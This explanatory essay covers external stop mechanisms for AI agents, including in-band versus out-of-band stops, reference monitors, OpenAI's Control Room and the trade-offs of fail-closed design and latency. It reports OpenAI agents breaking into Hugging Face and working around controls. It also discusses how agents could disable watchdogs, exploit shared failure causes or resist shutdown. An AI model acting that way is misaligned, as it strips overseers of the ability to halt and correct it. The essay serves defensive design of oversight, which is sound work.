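# Oversight from outside an AI system: whether it is necessary, and how external control points are designed

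## What it means for a control to be outside the system it controls

External oversight of an AI system means that people can watch, limit or halt the system using means that are not part of it. The model is the emergency stop on ordinary machinery, such as the red button beside an escalator that anyone can press to stop the steps. Lawmakers have begun to ask for something similar in AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill in the US Congress.

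Where a stop button would go on an AI system is unclear. The parts of a strong system run on many computers at once, so "there's no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). An escalator also cannot rewire its own stop button, while some AI systems can now do things of that kind. These problems raise the question of whether the means of stopping a system must lie outside it. That question has no clear answer until "outside" is defined, because people use the word for several different things.

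### One agent and three ways to stop it

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, acting on its own (for instance, by running commands or sending mail) and choosing each step based on the result of the last. Suppose a freight company uses an agent to move ten years of shipping records from an old database to a new one, which takes about nine hours. A trained model runs in its provider's data centre on an inference engine, the software that feeds text to the model and returns the model's output. A much simpler agent program runs on the freight company's own server. It sends the model the task and the history so far, receives a command, runs it, adds the result to the history and requests the next command. It also holds the passwords to both databases.

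At two in the morning, the engineer on duty sees in the old database's log that the agent is deleting records it has not yet copied, and she wants it to stop.

Agents that work for hours, like the one at the fictional company, already exist. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of one. Staff saw failures that the company's earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had added monitoring and new tests. OpenAI's explanation is that a model that works on a task for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

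The engineer can send the agent a message. She can order a watchdog, a small program on the same server, to end the agent's process. Or she can tell an authorisation service on the provider's computers to refuse the job any more model output. Each of these is a stop path, a chain of steps from the decision to stop a system to the moment its effects cease. The table marks which steps need the agent's cooperation and which the agent could alter beforehand.

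| Step | Message to the agent | Watchdog on the same server | Service elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer types "stop". | The engineer orders the watchdog to end the job. | The engineer orders the service to refuse the job. |
| 2 | The agent program adds her message to the text the model reads next. (alterable) | The watchdog finds the agent's process and asks the operating system to end it. (alterable) | The service records the job as stopped. |
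| 3 | The model reads the message and gives up the task. (needs cooperation) | The operating system ends the process. | The agent program requests its next command, and the inference engine checks the job with the service. |
| 4 | The model closes what it had opened. (needs cooperation) | No further commands go out. | The service refuses, and the engine returns nothing. |

The message is an in-band stop, meaning that it reaches the agent as input and works only if the agent complies. Even if it is not hostile, the model may misread the message, apply it to only one table of records and continue with the rest, or give it less weight than the instruction to finish by morning. The model also does not read anything until the current command ends.

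The watchdog is an out-of-band stop, meaning that it takes effect without the agent carrying out any step. On Unix-like operating systems, this is true only if the watchdog forcibly ends the agent's process, because a process can ignore a request to end. But the watchdog is a program on a server where the agent works, and an agent with administrator's rights there can change the watchdog's settings or delete it. The agent might delete it by mistake at eleven o'clock while clearing disk space, and the engineer would find out at two.

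The authorisation service is also out-of-band, and the agent cannot alter any step of it as long as it has no access to the provider's computers. Step 3 requires the agent program to make a request, but the program gets no commands without one, so withholding the request gains nothing. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an existing service of this type, which covers the company's research computers.

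These traces give a working test. A control is outside the agent if every step in the stop path happens without the agent's help and the agent could not have changed any step beforehand, given its permissions and skill. The watchdog meets the first condition but not the second, which shows that an out-of-band stop is not always outside the agent.

The test applies to any control point, meaning any place where someone can halt or limit a system by acting on something it needs, such as model output, power, network access or credentials. The engineer, for example, could also have revoked the agent's database passwords. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that works this way. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

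### A halt can leave a mess

Suppose the engineer chooses the authorisation service, and the model stops producing output a few seconds later. A deletion script that the agent launched at half past one is still running on the database server, because it doesn't need the model. Even after the script ends, thousands of records are in neither database.

She wanted a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm. The AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that legal instruments rarely specify what counts as one. Of the two examples he contrasts, the database job is closer to the process plant, where a shutdown has to follow a sequence, than to the escalator, which anyone can stop at once.

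Sending a message asking the agent to stop has an advantage here. An agent that cooperates has the record of what it opened and launched, so it can kill the script, restore the last batch and close the connections. An engineer might reasonably send the message first, wait one minute and then cut the output. If the agent does not comply, the deletion could continue for up to a minute longer, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do in that time.

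### Four senses of "outside"

People call a control "outside" in at least four senses, and the working test covers one of them. A control can be outside the system in one sense but inside it in another.

"Outside" often just means on separate equipment, which is useful because a control on another machine survives a crash of the agent's server. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants stops built into the hardware because safety work in software "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware" (speech reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*). But separate equipment isn't enough if the agent can still gain access to the control. If the administrator's password for the authorisation service sits in a file on the freight company's server, an agent that can read the file can take over the service, even though the service runs on another machine.

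Conversely, a control can be physically inside a system but designed to be beyond its reach. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence. The lock would be on the same chip that performs the model's calculations, but the model is meant to be unable to change it. This is still an aim because, according to Axios, the think tank holds that today's versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

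The working test measures whether a control is beyond the agent's power to change. The answer depends on the particular agent as well as the control, so it can change even when the control doesn't. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI concluded that without proper safeguards highly capable agents "are now able to work around technical controls". A list of permissions is therefore less informative than it used to be, because it records only what an agent is allowed to do, while the test also covers what the agent is able to do.

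A control can also be outside the system in that it relies on information the agent does not supply. This concerns how someone decides to stop the agent, which is separate from how well the stop mechanism works. The freight company's engineer looked at a log that the database writes. If she had relied on the agent's hourly progress reports, she might have read that the move was on schedule and not used the stop mechanism, however well it worked.

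OpenAI's arrangements show that a control can be separate from a system and still depend on information the system produces. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the chain of thought of the company's agents, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitor and the staff are both separate from the agent, but their evidence is text that the agent wrote. That text may still be good evidence. OpenAI claims that the present monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but this claim is about a past case the company already knew, and it does not make the information independent of the agent.

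Finally, a control can be under a different institution's authority. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew the models from everyone. The order came from outside the company, but the company had to carry it out, which required that it already have a working way to withdraw a model.

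The assessors who began work at OpenAI in November 2026 are another mixed case. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on the company's site. The assessors answer to their own institutions, but much of their information comes from OpenAI, with conditions attached. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these conditions from Apollo's announcement. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

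Another use of the word causes confusion because it is nearly the opposite of the working test. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which proposes a benchmark for kill switches, counts a switch as external if it acts only through what the agent reads, such as web pages and tool output, and as internal if it alters the model or the software running it. This suits the paper's purpose, because the owner of a website under attack from a stranger's agent controls only the website. But a text switch works only if the agent heeds the text, so it is an in-band stop. The authorisation service would count as internal under the paper's definition because it needs access to the inference engine.

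The paper states that its switch depends on corrigibility, which is an agent's disposition to accept, and not undermine, correction or shutdown by those responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues broke this notion down into four demands in 2015. The definition specifies "those responsible for it" because an agent that halts for any text telling it to halt is easy to stop but also easy for a stranger to sabotage.

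### Where the system ends

When Hugging Face stopped the intrusion in July, its defence was outside OpenAI's agents in nearly every sense. It belonged to another company, which detected and stopped the activity without knowing where it came from. That separation also meant Hugging Face could not have shut down the agents themselves. By Perez's account, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Whether Hugging Face "stopped the system" therefore depends on what counts as the system, and the same is true for the freight company.

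The system consists of the model's weights, the running copies of the model, and the software around them. The weights are the file of numbers that training produced, and none of the three stop paths affects them. If someone has stolen the weights and will run them elsewhere, the engineer has no control at all. The provider may be serving thousands of jobs from one model. Refusing output to the freight company's job does not affect the others, as intended, but it also does not stop a second agent that the first one started under a different job number. The surrounding software includes the agent program, its passwords, and the script still running in the database. Perez argues that agents are a distinctive legal problem because many parties share control and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

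One can also draw the boundary around the developer. The authorisation service then falls inside it, because the developer runs the service. The engineer is unaffected, since the service is still outside the agent in every way that concerns her. But the change matters to a regulator who suspects the developer of keeping a dangerous model in service because it earns money, and so doubts that the developer would shut it down.

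For the engineer's purposes, the system is best defined as the running copy, the agent program, its credentials and anything the agent has started. Under a narrower definition, she could report a successful stop while the deletions continued.

### Three positions

People who agree on all of the above still disagree about what to build. Some argue that the stop must be external, because an agent with a reason to continue can ignore a request and may disable whatever it can reach, so people should rely only on control points it cannot alter. Others argue that the agent itself must accept correction, because a capable enough agent will find a way around any barrier, and external stops can only delay it. Sceptics reply that the difficulty is overstated, since the agents that resist shutdown in theoretical arguments have goals that real systems need not have, and ordinary engineering can handle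 the remaining problems.

Much of this depends on whether agents will have a stake in staying switched on, and on how their skill will compare with that of the people who design the controls. Other disagreements are more practical. Suppose the freight company asks its agent before the move whether it will stop when told, and the agent says yes. People who trust the agent's disposition need a way to tell whether that answer is evidence of it. Suppose the company also tests the authorisation service one afternoon on a harmless job, and the output ends on time. Someone has to judge how much this shows about a night when the agent has administrator's rights and half a database left to finish. And if the engineer, the provider and a government agency disagree about whether the job should stop, it must be clear which of them may give the order and who must obey it.

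## The case for putting the stop outside

The central argument for an external stop is that a stop working through a process is least reliable when that process has gone wrong, which is when people need it most. The freight company's engineer wants to stop her agent because it is deleting records it has not copied, and whatever caused the deletions may also affect how the agent treats her message. Suppose the agent has a wrong list of what it has copied. If she writes that it is deleting uncopied records, it may check the list, conclude that she is mistaken and carry on.

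An invented example shows how misleading an ordinary success rate can be. Suppose the agent fails to obey a stop message in 1% of ordinary runs but in 40% of the runs where something has gone wrong with it, while an independent switch fails 5% of the time in both. If the company tested the two on ordinary runs, it might well choose the message. The message would look better even if the tests included some faulty runs. If 10 runs in every 1,000 were faulty, the message would fail in about 14 of the 1,000 and the switch in 50.

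But the company needs the stop in those 10 runs, so the failure rates that matter are the rates within them. The message fails in four of the 10, or 40%, and the switch fails in 5% on average.

This comparison assumes that the switch works as well in faulty runs as in others, so it matters whether the agent could have altered the switch beforehand. If a faulty agent sometimes disables the switch, it will fail more often. The switch would lose its whole advantage if the agent disabled it in about 37% of faulty runs.

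The argument also depends on obedience dropping when something goes wrong. If the agent obeyed 99% of the time even in faulty runs, the message would be the better stop. Anyone who relies on the message therefore has to show that obedience holds up in faulty runs, which are the hardest to produce in advance. An operator can still send the message first, because if the two stops fail independently in faulty runs, both fail together only 2% of the time.

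### Why chemical plants separate safety from control

Engineers who build chemical plants and refineries faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. A plant has a control system, which keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. It also has a safety system, which shuts the process down if a reading passes a limit and otherwise does nothing.

Suppose a reactor's control system opens a cooling-water valve further as the temperature rises. If the temperature sensor sticks at 80 degrees, the control system leaves the valve nearly closed while the reactor gets hotter. A safety system that reads the same sensor also gets 80 degrees and does nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two safeguards that people had counted as independent.

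IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these safety systems, has a clause on preventing common-cause and related failures. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), the 61508 Association's guide for companies that buy and run such systems, explains why engineers normally keep the safety system separate from the control system. Its first reason is common-cause failure, but the others also apply to AI. Engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. Similarly, a company that replaces its agent's model every few months would rather not re-examine its stop mechanism each time. Separation also makes the safety system easier to check and to protect from intruders.

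Separation has to cover everything the safety system uses, including the sensors, the wiring, the computer that makes the decision and the valves that carry it out. At the freight company, the agent's progress reports are like the stuck sensor, and the database's own log is like a separate sensor.

Plants vary in how much they separate the two systems. The 61508 Association describes systems as "air-gapped" when they have separate computers, networks and engineering tools, often from different suppliers, and calls this a legacy concept. Plants increasingly put both systems on a common network, sometimes with a shared engineering workstation, and a few run them on the same computer. The association accepts that a shared computer may have advantages but warns that it may require significant extra technical and organisational measures.

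When one supplier provides both systems, the same team may design, modify and maintain both, so the association recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures. The same risk arises if the programmers who build an agent also build its stop mechanism. If they wrongly believe that the agent cannot start other programs, both pieces of software will contain that mistake, even if they run in different locations.

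### Why rockets carry a separate termination system

If a rocket turns towards a town, someone has to end its flight, and the rocket may have turned because its guidance failed. US test ranges can therefore require a rocket to carry a flight termination system, which cuts the engines or breaks up the vehicle. Under the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), no failure elsewhere on the vehicle may prevent this system from working. It has its own main power source. It may share a component with another system only if the range's safety office approves and the launching organisation shows that sharing does not make termination less reliable.

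The termination system is mounted on the rocket it is meant to stop, so its independence has to come from its design rather than from distance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Termination Systems, Components, Installation, and Monitoring* (2008), which set the US rules for commercial launches at the time, required designers to install duplicate components and mount them so that damage to one would not disable the other. The rules also required that no single failure could disable the system, and that its predicted reliability be 0.999 with 95% confidence. The radio-commanded part had to survive the break-up of the rocket until it had finished its work or the break-up itself had ended the flight, because break-up was one of the situations in which the system might be needed.

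The ranges also consider how long a stop takes. Most accept up to a quarter of a second between the command and the end of powered flight. The Range Commanders Council points out that planners must add the delays in tracking the rocket, displaying its position, waiting for the safety officer to react and transmitting the command. The rocket keeps moving towards the town during all of these delays.

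An independent stop can operate when nobody wants it to. According to NASA (2023), designers of termination systems for commercial uncrewed rockets concentrate on making them fire when needed, and these systems lack the usual protections against accidental firing that crewed vehicles have. With a crew aboard, an accidental firing would defeat the emergency escape system, so NASA requires that no two faults together be able to cause one. A false stop at the freight company would be less terrible, but it would still leave thousands of records in neither database. The 5% failure rate in the earlier example covers only the times the switch does nothing when someone uses it, so the company would also want to know how often the switch stops a healthy job.

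### How much a shared fault costs

The benefit of a second safeguard is easy to overestimate. Suppose the company installs two, and each fails on 1% of the occasions when someone needs it. The chance that both fail together is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, only if the failures are independent.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. For example, both might rely on the same login service, which is sometimes down. The shared cause then disables both on 0.1% of occasions. Each safeguard also fails for reasons of its own on 0.9% of occasions, and sometimes these failures coincide. The chance that both fail is approximately

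(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,

or about once in 925 occasions. The pair is almost eleven times less reliable than the company thought, and more than nine-tenths of the joint failures come from the login service.

Adding a third safeguard that uses the same login service would hardly help. All three would still fail together about once in 999 occasions, compared with once in a million if they were independent. The company would do much better to keep two safeguards and reduce what they share. If only 1% of their failures had a common cause, both would fail together about once in 5,050 occasions.

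Shared causes of failure are easy to miss because they often lie outside the safeguards. For example, if two safeguards both operate only after the engineer on duty notices a problem, both fail when she is asleep.

### A plant does not reason about its safety system

An obvious objection to these comparisons is that a reactor cannot try to defeat its safety system, but an AI agent might. Sensors stick and batteries run down for reasons unrelated to the shutdown valve, so engineers can count these failures and treat them as chance. An agent that can run commands and read documentation could find the switch and disable it, perhaps because being stopped would prevent it from finishing its task. It might also search for a weakness that two safeguards share. The 1% and 5% figures in the examples describe breakdowns, so they are not evidence of how a safeguard performs when something works against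 it.

Computer security specialists made a similar point about their own field half a century ago. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) argued that operating systems shared by several users at once gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate attempts to get past the controls. It was tempting to infer that these systems were secure because they already had to protect each user from the others' faulty programs. The objection is therefore right that success against accidents does not establish success against an opponent. But the case for external control also draws on computer security, which has planned for opponents from the start.

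James Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) with a panel of experts for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence was to put a barrier around the machine and clear everyone inside the barrier to the highest level. Anderson explains that this does nothing about a "malicious user", who has legitimate access and can write and run programs of any kind. An AI agent with a login and a command line is in much the same position.

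The panel chose the term "malicious user" partly to avoid arguments about motive. According to Anderson, the defence need not distinguish a foreign agent from a misguided or disgruntled employee. This is useful for AI because people disagree about whether models have goals in any serious sense. A designer protecting a stop mechanism can ask what the model could do to it without settling that disagreement.

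### The reference monitor

The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what an outside authority has allowed. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". The monitor also makes it possible to stop a program without its cooperation. If someone deletes the program's row, its next attempt to use anything fails.

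Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking.

**It must be tamper-proof.** This rules out any mechanism that the programs under control can alter, such as the watchdog on the freight company's server. The requirement also covers tampering by hand, so it rules out a mechanism that anyone who walks up to the machine can switch off.

**It must always be invoked.** This rules out exemptions. If designers suspend the check for certain programs, they have to treat those programs as part of the security mechanism and hold them to the other two requirements. The freight company's authorisation service checks requests for model output but not commands to the database, so it missed the deletion script. A check at the database would have covered it.

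**The mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.** The panel doubted that trial attacks could establish that a more complex mechanism works in every case. Testers who break in have found a flaw, but if they fail, Anderson concludes only that the system's security is unknown. A large model used as an AI monitor does not meet this requirement, because nobody can yet analyse such a model completely. It may still be good at raising the alarm, but the component that then cuts off the agent can be much simpler.

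Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was the right kind of check. But a program had to call on the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself also failed the requirements for a checking mechanism. Its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times, which showed that it could be tampered with.

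### What survives the objection

The argument about faulty runs still holds, and it is stronger if the agent may resist. An agent that misreads its situation might still obey a stop message 60% of the time, but one that acts to avoid being stopped might almost never obey. The message is then nearly useless in the runs where it is needed, while a switch that the agent cannot alter works as well as before.

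Failure rates calculated for physical hazards do not apply to a switch that faces a resourceful agent. The 0.999 reliability figure for a flight termination system predicted how parts would perform under heat, vibration and shock, which do not target the weakest component. Nobody can give a similar figure for the switch without knowing what the agent can do, and the figure would go out of date when a more capable model arrived. Designers can still remove shared causes of failure, and they have more reason to do so when the agent may be looking for one, but they cannot rely on a combined failure rate calculated by multiplying two separate rates.

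The reference monitor also has limits that matter more for an agent than for the users Anderson had in mind. The design assumes that the system correctly identifies who is giving each instruction, that nobody can interfere with the hardware or the communication lines, and that the equipment works. An agent that obtained the engineer's password, or persuaded her to extend its permissions, would pass every check. The monitor doesn't check whether an agent is using its permissions well. The freight company's agent needed permission to delete old records to do its job, so the monitor would have allowed every deletion. Someone therefore still needs to be able to stop an agent, even when its access is limited.

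The case for an external stop also depends on designers keeping the stop beyond the agent's reach. Those who want the agent itself to accept correction doubt that designers can do this for long. Even while they can, it matters when they build the stop. Anderson thought that adding protection to an existing system was unlikely to make it secure, because the designers of existing systems had assumed that violations would be accidental. A company that gives its agent administrator's rights and later adds a watchdog to the same server repeats that mistake. It would do better to decide where the stop will be, and what the agent must never be able to change, before giving the agent any permissions.

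## How an external control point is designed

The designer of an external stop has to decide what must stop, where to act on it, what happens if the control breaks, how quickly the stop works and what condition it leaves the system in. The order matters because a company that buys a switch before deciding what must stop may end up with one that acts on something else.

### What must stop

The freight company's engineer has to stop the agent and everything it has started. Besides the deletion script, that may include a clean-up scheduled for four o'clock or a second agent.

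The engineer can't track all of this down alone at two in the morning, so the company has to prepare for the search. It could give the agent a user account that no person or other program uses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026, and *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists one identity per agent among the measures. The engineer could then look up everything running under that account, though she would still miss anything the agent had done with someone else's password.

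The old database and its log must also keep running, because customers are still using the database and the log is the engineer's only independent evidence of what the agent is doing. She needs to keep her own connection to the server as well.

### Where to act

The company might start by writing limits into the agent's instructions, including when to stop and ask. The NCSC recommends such instructions but warns against relying on them alone. One reason is that an agent on a long task, such as a nine-hour job, may lose important constraints when software compresses earlier text to make room for more, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. To address this, the NCSC recommends repeating critical instructions and adding technical controls.

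Those controls act on something the agent needs. The table compares six places where they can act. A tool gateway is a program that relays or blocks the agent's commands to databases, mail systems and other tools.

| Place to act | What it covers | Speed | What else it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | Everything on the machines that lose power | At once, if backup power goes too | Every other job on those machines | Scripts and copies on other machines |
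| Network | All traffic over the link | At once | Other programs that use the link | Local programs, and scripts on other machines |
| Inference engine | Every agent that gets its model output there | Seconds, if engines reuse recent permissions | Nothing, if each job has its own identifier | The agent program and its scripts |
| Credentials | Whatever the password or key opens | At the next check of the credential | Other programs that share the credential | Connections already open |
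| Tool gateway | Every command that goes through it | At the next command | Little, if the rule names one agent | The model, and commands already sent |
| The agent's own process | One copy of the agent program | At once | Nothing | Scripts, and other copies of the agent |

Cutting the power is often the clumsiest way to stop an AI system, even though it looks the surest. Data centres have batteries and generators that keep machines running when the mains supply fails, so the switch has to cut those off too. It may also stop a lot of other work. TechRadar reports that Richard Ho of OpenAI, who wants real-time kill switches in AI clusters, warned that a single rack of computers could come to need a megawatt. A rack that size could be running many people's jobs.

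The other methods have practical problems. If the engineer disconnects the company's server from the network, the agent program can no longer reach the model or either database, but she can't reach the server either unless she has a separate way in. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so revoking the agent's password at five past two doesn't close a connection it opened at eleven. If she ends the agent's process, a supervisor program, which servers often run to recover from crashes, may restart it.

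For a company with many agents, the inference engine is usually the best first choice of control point. An agent needs model output at every step, and the engine can refuse one job without affecting the rest. But refusing model output does not stop the deletion script. To stop it, someone has to lock the agent's database account and close its connections. The freight company therefore needs both controls, and it should check that they don't depend on the same login service.

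A stop control that cannot target a single job also interrupts work that could safely continue. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. The company reports that the wider security work brought great cost and delays to its research. In September it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

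### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026. It acts at the inference engine and can stop a single research job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and requests an identifier, linking the job to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run).
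2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. The job's code attaches the identifier to each request it sends to an inference engine.
4. Before producing any output, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run.
5. If it does, the model generates a response and the engine returns it.
6. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
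7. The job's code requests more output. The engine checks again, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the identifier covers every model and engine the job uses. One order can therefore stop an experiment with three models on 50 engines, and the person giving it doesn't have to know where the engines are.

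The order can also come from software. All of OpenAI's frontier training now runs alongside a monitor, a second model that watches the model being trained and can order Control Room to stop the job, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report on the Russian news site The Insider. Control Room doesn't assess whether a job is dangerous, so its usefulness depends on the monitors and people who give it orders.

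### Why the check is in the engine

OpenAI put the check in the inference layer rather than in each research job's code, where the job would have had to request permission and shut itself down if refused. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the company chose the inference layer because it has a small number of uniform code paths, whereas research jobs are decentralised and change often.

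Suppose researchers run 300 different job programs, and each has a 99% chance of containing a working check. The chance that all 300 work is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and on average three jobs have no working check. When the researchers have rewritten half of the programs a month later, someone has to examine those again. If the check is in the engine instead, it covers a new job from its first request, even if the job's author never thought about stopping it.

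Job code has the same weakness as the watchdog on the freight company's server, because it runs the agent's commands and the agent may be able to interfere with it.

Because the check is in one place, a single mistake in the engine's code could disable the stop for every job. The check therefore has to be small enough for people to analyse completely, like Anderson's reference monitor. A check that looks up an identifier and returns yes or no can be that small.

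### What Control Room leaves out

OpenAI defines its stop as the point at which "further progress is no longer possible", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The model can make no further progress after that point, but the job may. The job's own code continues to run after a stop, as CIOL and ETV Bharat both note, so a script that needs no further model output could finish its work.

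Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research computers. The infrastructure that serves customers is more centralised and, according to Raj, already has systems for taking down a model deployment. Taking down a deployment would presumably affect every customer using it, so it is less selective than the service in the freight company example, which can refuse a single job.

The check also has no effect on an engine that doesn't perform it. For example, a researcher might start an old version of the engine software without realising that it lacks the check. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the scheme. One way to do this is to compare busy processors with the register of jobs and investigate any that have no registered job. This search covers only computers the company knows about, so it would not find stolen weights running elsewhere.

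According to CIOL, at the time of the announcement OpenAI had not disclosed any independent results on how Control Room performs under different conditions, how often it had used the system to end jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. The design is sound in principle, but the claims about its speed and reliability come from OpenAI itself.

### When the control itself breaks

A control is fail-closed if the controlled system stops when the control breaks. Control Room is fail-closed, so engines refuse all requests while the service is unavailable. The Insider reported in November that this behavior already applied to research on frontier models and would extend to the remaining research within days.

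If jobs can continue when the service is down, a faulty cable won't interrupt them, but anything that can take down the service can also disable the stop. Even an agent that overloads the service by accident could do this. Under a fail-closed rule, an agent that takes down the service stops receiving model output.

The drawback of a fail-closed rule is that work stops whenever the control fails. A control that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and every job stops during those hours. Faults in shared infrastructure can last for hours. In December 2024, an internal change to OpenAI's telemetry, the software that reports how its computers are running, degraded or took down all the company's services for more than four hours.

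Long outages also tempt people to bypass the control. After losing a few nights of work, a research team with a deadline will want a setting that lets its jobs run without permission, and if that setting exists, the control is no longer fail-closed. It is better to run several copies of the service so that one failure doesn't stop everything. The copies then have to share every stop order, because an engine might otherwise get permission from a copy that hasn't received it.

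A fail-closed design protects only against failures that the engine can detect. The engine refuses output if the service stops replying, but if the service keeps replying after its record of stopped jobs freezes, it will approve jobs that someone stopped after the freeze. Designers can reduce this risk by including the time of the record's last update in each reply, so that the engine can reject replies based on an outdated record.

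Stopping is not always the safe response to a broken control. Many electrically locked doors unlock when the power fails so that people can escape a fire. If an agent were regulating a cooling pump, blocking its output could be more dangerous than letting it continue, and the designer would need a simple backup controller to take over. The freight company doesn't have this problem, because nobody is hurt if the move finishes a day late.

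### How long a stop takes

OpenAI gives 35 seconds as the longest Control Room takes to end a job's model output after receiving an order. Suppose someone orders a stop for 1,000 agents, each with its own job identifier, and each agent acts every two seconds. Before the last one stops, they can take up to

1,000 × 35 ÷ 2 = 17,500

further actions. An action can be as small as reading a file or as large as starting a script that deletes a million records, so the damage might be nil or very great.

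OpenAI attributes the lag to a caching layer. When an engine receives permission for a job, it stores that permission and treats it as valid for a set time instead of asking the central service again. Without caching, these 1,000 agents alone would generate 500 checks a second, and each request would have to wait for the reply.

Suppose that time is 35 seconds and accounts for the whole lag. An engine gets permission for a job at 2:00:00, and the engineer orders the job to stop at 2:00:01. The engine continues to serve the job until the permission runs out at 2:00:35, because it doesn't check again before then. Another job's permission might run out at 2:00:02. If the permissions expire at evenly spread times, the average job continues for 17.5 seconds and the agents take about 8,750 further actions in total. But with 1,000 jobs, the last one to stop will almost always take close to the full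 35 seconds.

Caching permissions for less time requires more checks. With 35-second permissions, the 1,000 jobs generate about 29 checks a second. Five-second permissions would raise this to 200 and reduce the maximum number of further actions to 2,500. Below two seconds, caching doesn't reduce the number of checks, because each permission expires before the agent's next request.

Shorter permissions also mean that the fail-closed rule interrupts more jobs when the service is unreachable. A ten-second outage would interrupt about 29% of jobs with 35-second permissions, because only those jobs' permissions would expire during the outage. It would interrupt every job with five-second permissions.

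Designers can avoid much of this trade-off by having the service send each stop order directly to the engines, which discard the cached permission. The stop takes effect as soon as the message arrives, and if the message is lost, the permission still expires. This requires the service to track which engines hold permission for which jobs. OpenAI is working to reduce the lag to zero.

Even with no lag, someone would still have to notice a problem and decide to stop the agents, which often takes much longer than the lag itself. If OpenAI's staff use all of the 30 minutes they have to dismiss an alarm, the same 1,000 agents can take 900,000 actions before anyone orders a stop. Removing the 35-second lag would then shorten the total time by less than 2%. The lag matters much more when a monitor can order the stop itself. However, OpenAI estimates that its continuous monitoring adds roughly 20%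 to the computing that the monitored work needs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports the NCSC's advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. They should also make it easy for outsiders to recognise that an agent's activity comes from them. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it in July, so it could not ask OpenAI to stop them. If an agent identifies its owner in every connection, outsiders know whom to contact, which could shorten the delay in stopping it by hours or days.

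Engineers need a specific time limit in place of "immediately" before they can design the stop. The freight company can calculate one from the damage it can tolerate. If the agent deletes 200 records a second and the company could re-enter 12,000 by hand, it has one minute from the first wrong deletion to notice the problem and stop the agent. An engineer who checks the log once an hour cannot meet that limit, however fast the switch works, so the company would have to automate the stop or slow the deletions down.

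### Permissions that run out

The cached permission that delays a stop also expires unless someone renews it. This is useful because a revocation order has to arrive to take effect, while the permission will expire even if the network is down and no engineer is available. Professional Security reports that Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a software security company, includes expiring credentials among the controls he thinks the NCSC's advice implies, and that he says most of these controls are outside the model.

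Suppose the freight company gives its agent a database password that lasts 30 minutes. A nine-hour move then needs 17 renewals after the first password, and the company has to decide what triggers each one. If a program renews the password automatically, the expiry protects the company when that program breaks or loses contact, but not when the agent misbehaves while everything else is working.

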